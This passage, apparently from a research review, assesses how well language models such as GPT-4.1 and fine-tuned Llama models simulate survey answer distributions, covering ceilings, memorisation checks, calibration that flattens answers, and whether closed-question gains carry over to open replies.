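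| Conservative–liberal gap | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Noise explains almost none of the shortfall on averages and variances, because the two halves of the sample agree closely. The model predicted the city–county gap in one half of the sample nearly as well as the other half did. The ranking by ideology is unreliable because conservatives and liberals differed by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations on these mostly local questions, but the model's 0.08 is still far below what a perfect prediction would reach.

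The study uses the split-half figure as the upper limit, which makes the result for employment look as good as it could be. But a prediction can exceed that figure, because it may be less noisy than either half of the respondents. On ideology, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 2024 survey correlated at 0.47 with half the respondents, while the two halves correlated at 0.35 with each other. By the ceiling in the last column, the employment ranking still had much room for improvement. That ranking is also based on only 51 unemployed respondents.

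The group rankings use signed gaps, so a model can do well by predicting which group will give the higher answer. GPT-4.1 got the direction right on 86 percent of questions for place and for race, 71 percent for employment and 52 percent for ideology. When the researchers ranked questions by the size of the gap alone, the correlation fell to 0.48 for place and to between −0.05 and 0.12 for race, employment and ideology. The simulation therefore would not have helped a survey designer find the questions that most divide Black and White residents.

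Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model could have seen earlier results for them. Dropping these ten raised the correlation to 0.80 for averages and to 0.92 for the city–county gap, but lowered it to 0.58 for race. Recall of the earlier survey therefore does not explain the main result.

With only 22 questions, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of averages is wide, from 0.34 to 0.90. A coding error had also discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. The researchers recomputed the predictions from the stored responses without using any 2026 data, which is a reasonable correction. Under the original registered predictions, the correlation was 0.62 for averages, 0.36 for ideology and 0.43 for employment, and the employment correlation missed its threshold.

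As a baseline, the researchers took each prediction from the 2025 question with the most similar wording. The correlation was only 0.22 for averages, but for variance it was 0.43, higher than the model's. The baseline is crude, since it matched a question about how often people walk with one about how often they attend religious services. Asking a few local survey researchers to rank the questions would have been a harder test.

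### Good ranking, inaccurate shares

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the questions when ranked by average answer. If a model put every average 0.1 too high, its correlation would still be 1. GPT-4.1's averages were fairly close to the human ones, with half of them within about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. But an average can be correct even when the share of respondents giving each answer is wrong. On satisfaction with local businesses, people and simulated respondents both averaged 0.55, but the variance was 0.07 for people and 0.03 for the simulation.

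The simulated respondents mostly chose one or two options. For example, 85 percent of them said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real people, and 75 percent wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30 percent. A statistical test found that the two distributions differed on 20 of the 22 questions. With more than 1,000 respondents in each group, that test can detect a gap of about six percentage points in the cumulative shares, so a difference on 20 questions doesn't by itself mean that the errors were large, although the cumulative gap on walking was 63 points.

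Fine-tuning improved how much the answers varied but not where they fell. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on 100 respondents each from earlier surveys. Training raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human 0.10, and the correlation for variance to 0.43 and 0.44. However, the distributions now differed from people's on 21 of the 22 questions for one version and on all 22 for the other.

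The largest errors were on questions about people's own street or plans, such as how many neighbors they know by name. The simulated answers also showed too much knowledge of the city. Only 4 percent reported knowing nothing about the Homeland neighborhood, compared with 56 percent of real residents' answers. These results come from one city and one 2025 model with unusually detailed prompts, so results on other surveys may be better or worse.

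### Training on the scores themselves

A model trained to match the share of survey respondents who chose each answer can be expected to score better on the questions used in training. The improvement matters only if it extends to other questions or groups.

The simplest approach is to adjust the model's percentages without changing the model. Kambhatla and colleagues did this to achieve the average gain of 16.3 percent described earlier. They held out a tenth of the questions for testing, but the three surveys, on science and health, US opinion and world values, supplied only 92 questions between them, so the test covers only a handful from each. They also fitted separate regressions for each survey, so it is unclear whether a correction learned on one survey would help on another.

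One to ten examples, each with one group's answers to one question, were often enough to train the correction, which may be because it learned something very simple. The regression adjusts each option's share separately and then rescales the results to add up to one. If it turned every share into the same number, it would change any model's answer into equal shares for every option.

On the World Values Survey, much of the gain from correction probably came from flattening the answers. Without demographic prompts, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their scores had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before. Four different models are unlikely to reach the same score unless the correction erased most of what distinguished them. The main results don't include a score for a uniform guess to check this against.

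Flattening would also fit the earlier finding that scores fell for Australia and New Zealand and for Northern Europe, where the models had already done well. On the US questions, the gains were nearly equal across political groups, at 3.0 to 3.4 points, and the models still matched very conservative people worst.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* reports a more demanding test, using fine-tuned models. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the training part of SubPOP, a data set they assembled. This part contains 3,229 questions from Pew surveys outside OpinionQA, with the answer shares of 22 US groups. Training minimized the KL divergence from people's shares to the model's. The researchers then tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives normalized Wasserstein distances for the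 largest model.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| People, resampled | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The paper reports a reduction across models of 32 to 46 percent on OpinionQA and 39 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. Its published averages give somewhat lower figures, of 32 to 40 and 34 to 42 percent, but either way the gain carried over to a survey that the model had not trained on. The gain depended largely on training on the full shares. Llama 2 7B's distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.173 to 0.106 when it trained on them, but only to 0.163 when it learned just each group's most popular answer.

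The OpinionQA results were public before these models existed, so the models may be recalling them here too. Before fine-tuning, though, Llama 2 7B barely beat a uniform guess, so it was not using any tables it had memorized. Fine-tuning might have made memorized results easier to retrieve, and testing on held-out questions can't rule this out.

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned about specific groups or had become better at matching Americans in general. They compared each group's real answers with the model's answers for that group and for other groups. After training, the model's answers matched a group's real answers less closely the further the education level in the prompt was from that group's own. Real people's answers differ between education levels in the same way. Before training, the model didn't show this pattern. The training data included only two of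 the six education groups.

Small groups gained the least from training. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 43 percent of the gap to the noise floor for groups not in the training data, but only 30 percent for Orthodox Christians and 28 percent for people in the "other" category for race. Among groups in the training data, it closed about 38 percent of the gap for both Muslims and Hindus, near the bottom of the range. Subtracting the noise floor makes the gains for small groups look larger. Without that subtraction, training reduced the distance by 21 percent for Muslims and 24 percent for Hindus, compared with 39 percent for the average group.

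More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the set produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full set. The researchers estimate that a set 25 times as large would lower Mistral 7B's score from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the noise floor.

Pham and colleagues propose a method that gives the model up to ten related items from the World Values Survey for each new question, along with theelected country's answers to them. The model then rates each answer option on eight value scales, such as support for equality, and uses these ratings and the retrieved items to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. Training rewards correct ratings and a low JS divergence between the estimated percentages and people's answers.

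On 2,203 questions from Pew's global surveys, the average JS divergence was 0.16, a third lower than when the models stated percentages. The average was 0.23 on the 200 questions from 2025, which covered subjects missing from the World Values Survey, such as music and food. That was still 21 percent better than the best alternative. The higher divergence suggests that the method works less well on unfamiliar subjects, although the new questions may also have been harder to predict.

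Training on the score helped all but one model on the Pew questions, but it made two weaker models, with eight billion parameters each, worse on the unfamiliar subjects. The researchers attribute this to mistakes in rating the answer options. The headline figures are averages over countries, so they don't show which populations gained least. Because the method looks up a country's own answers, its success on new questions is no evidence that it would work for a country without survey data.

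Huang, Li and Shao argue in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that conventional fine-tuning mostly fits the distributions in the training set and has difficulty exceeding the accuracy of those data. It is therefore useful to compare a trained model with an estimate taken directly from its training data.

### From closed questions to answers that users read

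A better score on closed questions does not necessarily change what a user sees. The regressions that Kambhatla and colleagues use adjust percentages after the model has produced them, so they raise the score without changing the model's replies. SubPOP changes the model itself, but trains only the probabilities it assigns to answer letters.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether training a model to choose answer letters affects its ordinary replies. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance on held-out questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13, and training on one topic nearly always helped with others. Jo then collected 100 replies to each of eight open prompts, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and could not discern a difference from the original model.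 Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, fell on almost every subject shown. The similar replies fit the idea that the model had learned only how to choose letters, but one person reading replies to eight prompts could easily miss a modest change in opinion.

The strongest evidence against scores carrying over to new questions is the gender-bias test by Merzlyakova and colleagues. Mistral 7B was the most biased model on closed questions but the least biased when it could write its own answers. If a change of format can reverse a ranking, a closed-question score is a poor basis for choosing the chatbot whose replies best reflect a population.

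There is better evidence that a general lack of variety carries over from closed questions to written replies. Assistant training narrows a model's choices on closed questions. Lake and colleagues found that it also made written replies more alike, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that it made them less like people's. If a model's answers to closed questions are heavily concentrated on a few options, that is a reason to check whether its written replies are repetitive, though it doesn't show which views those replies will contain.

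Researchers can also train directly on open answers, as Jo did with questions from the game show *Family Feud*. When asked to name something other than books that people read, for example, 49 of 100 people answered "magazines". Training lowered the average total variation distance (TV) on new questions by 0.07, to 0.67, which is still a poor match. It also made the model break off about a third of its short stories early and tell jokes without punchlines.

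A proper test would ask people and several models the same questions, with and without answer options, and check whether the models rank in the same order both ways. It would need new human answers for the version without options, because the share of people giving each answer also changes with the format. This happened when pollsters asked about the 2008 election with and without a list of issues, so a model that perfectly matched the answers given with the list would have been wrong about those given without it.
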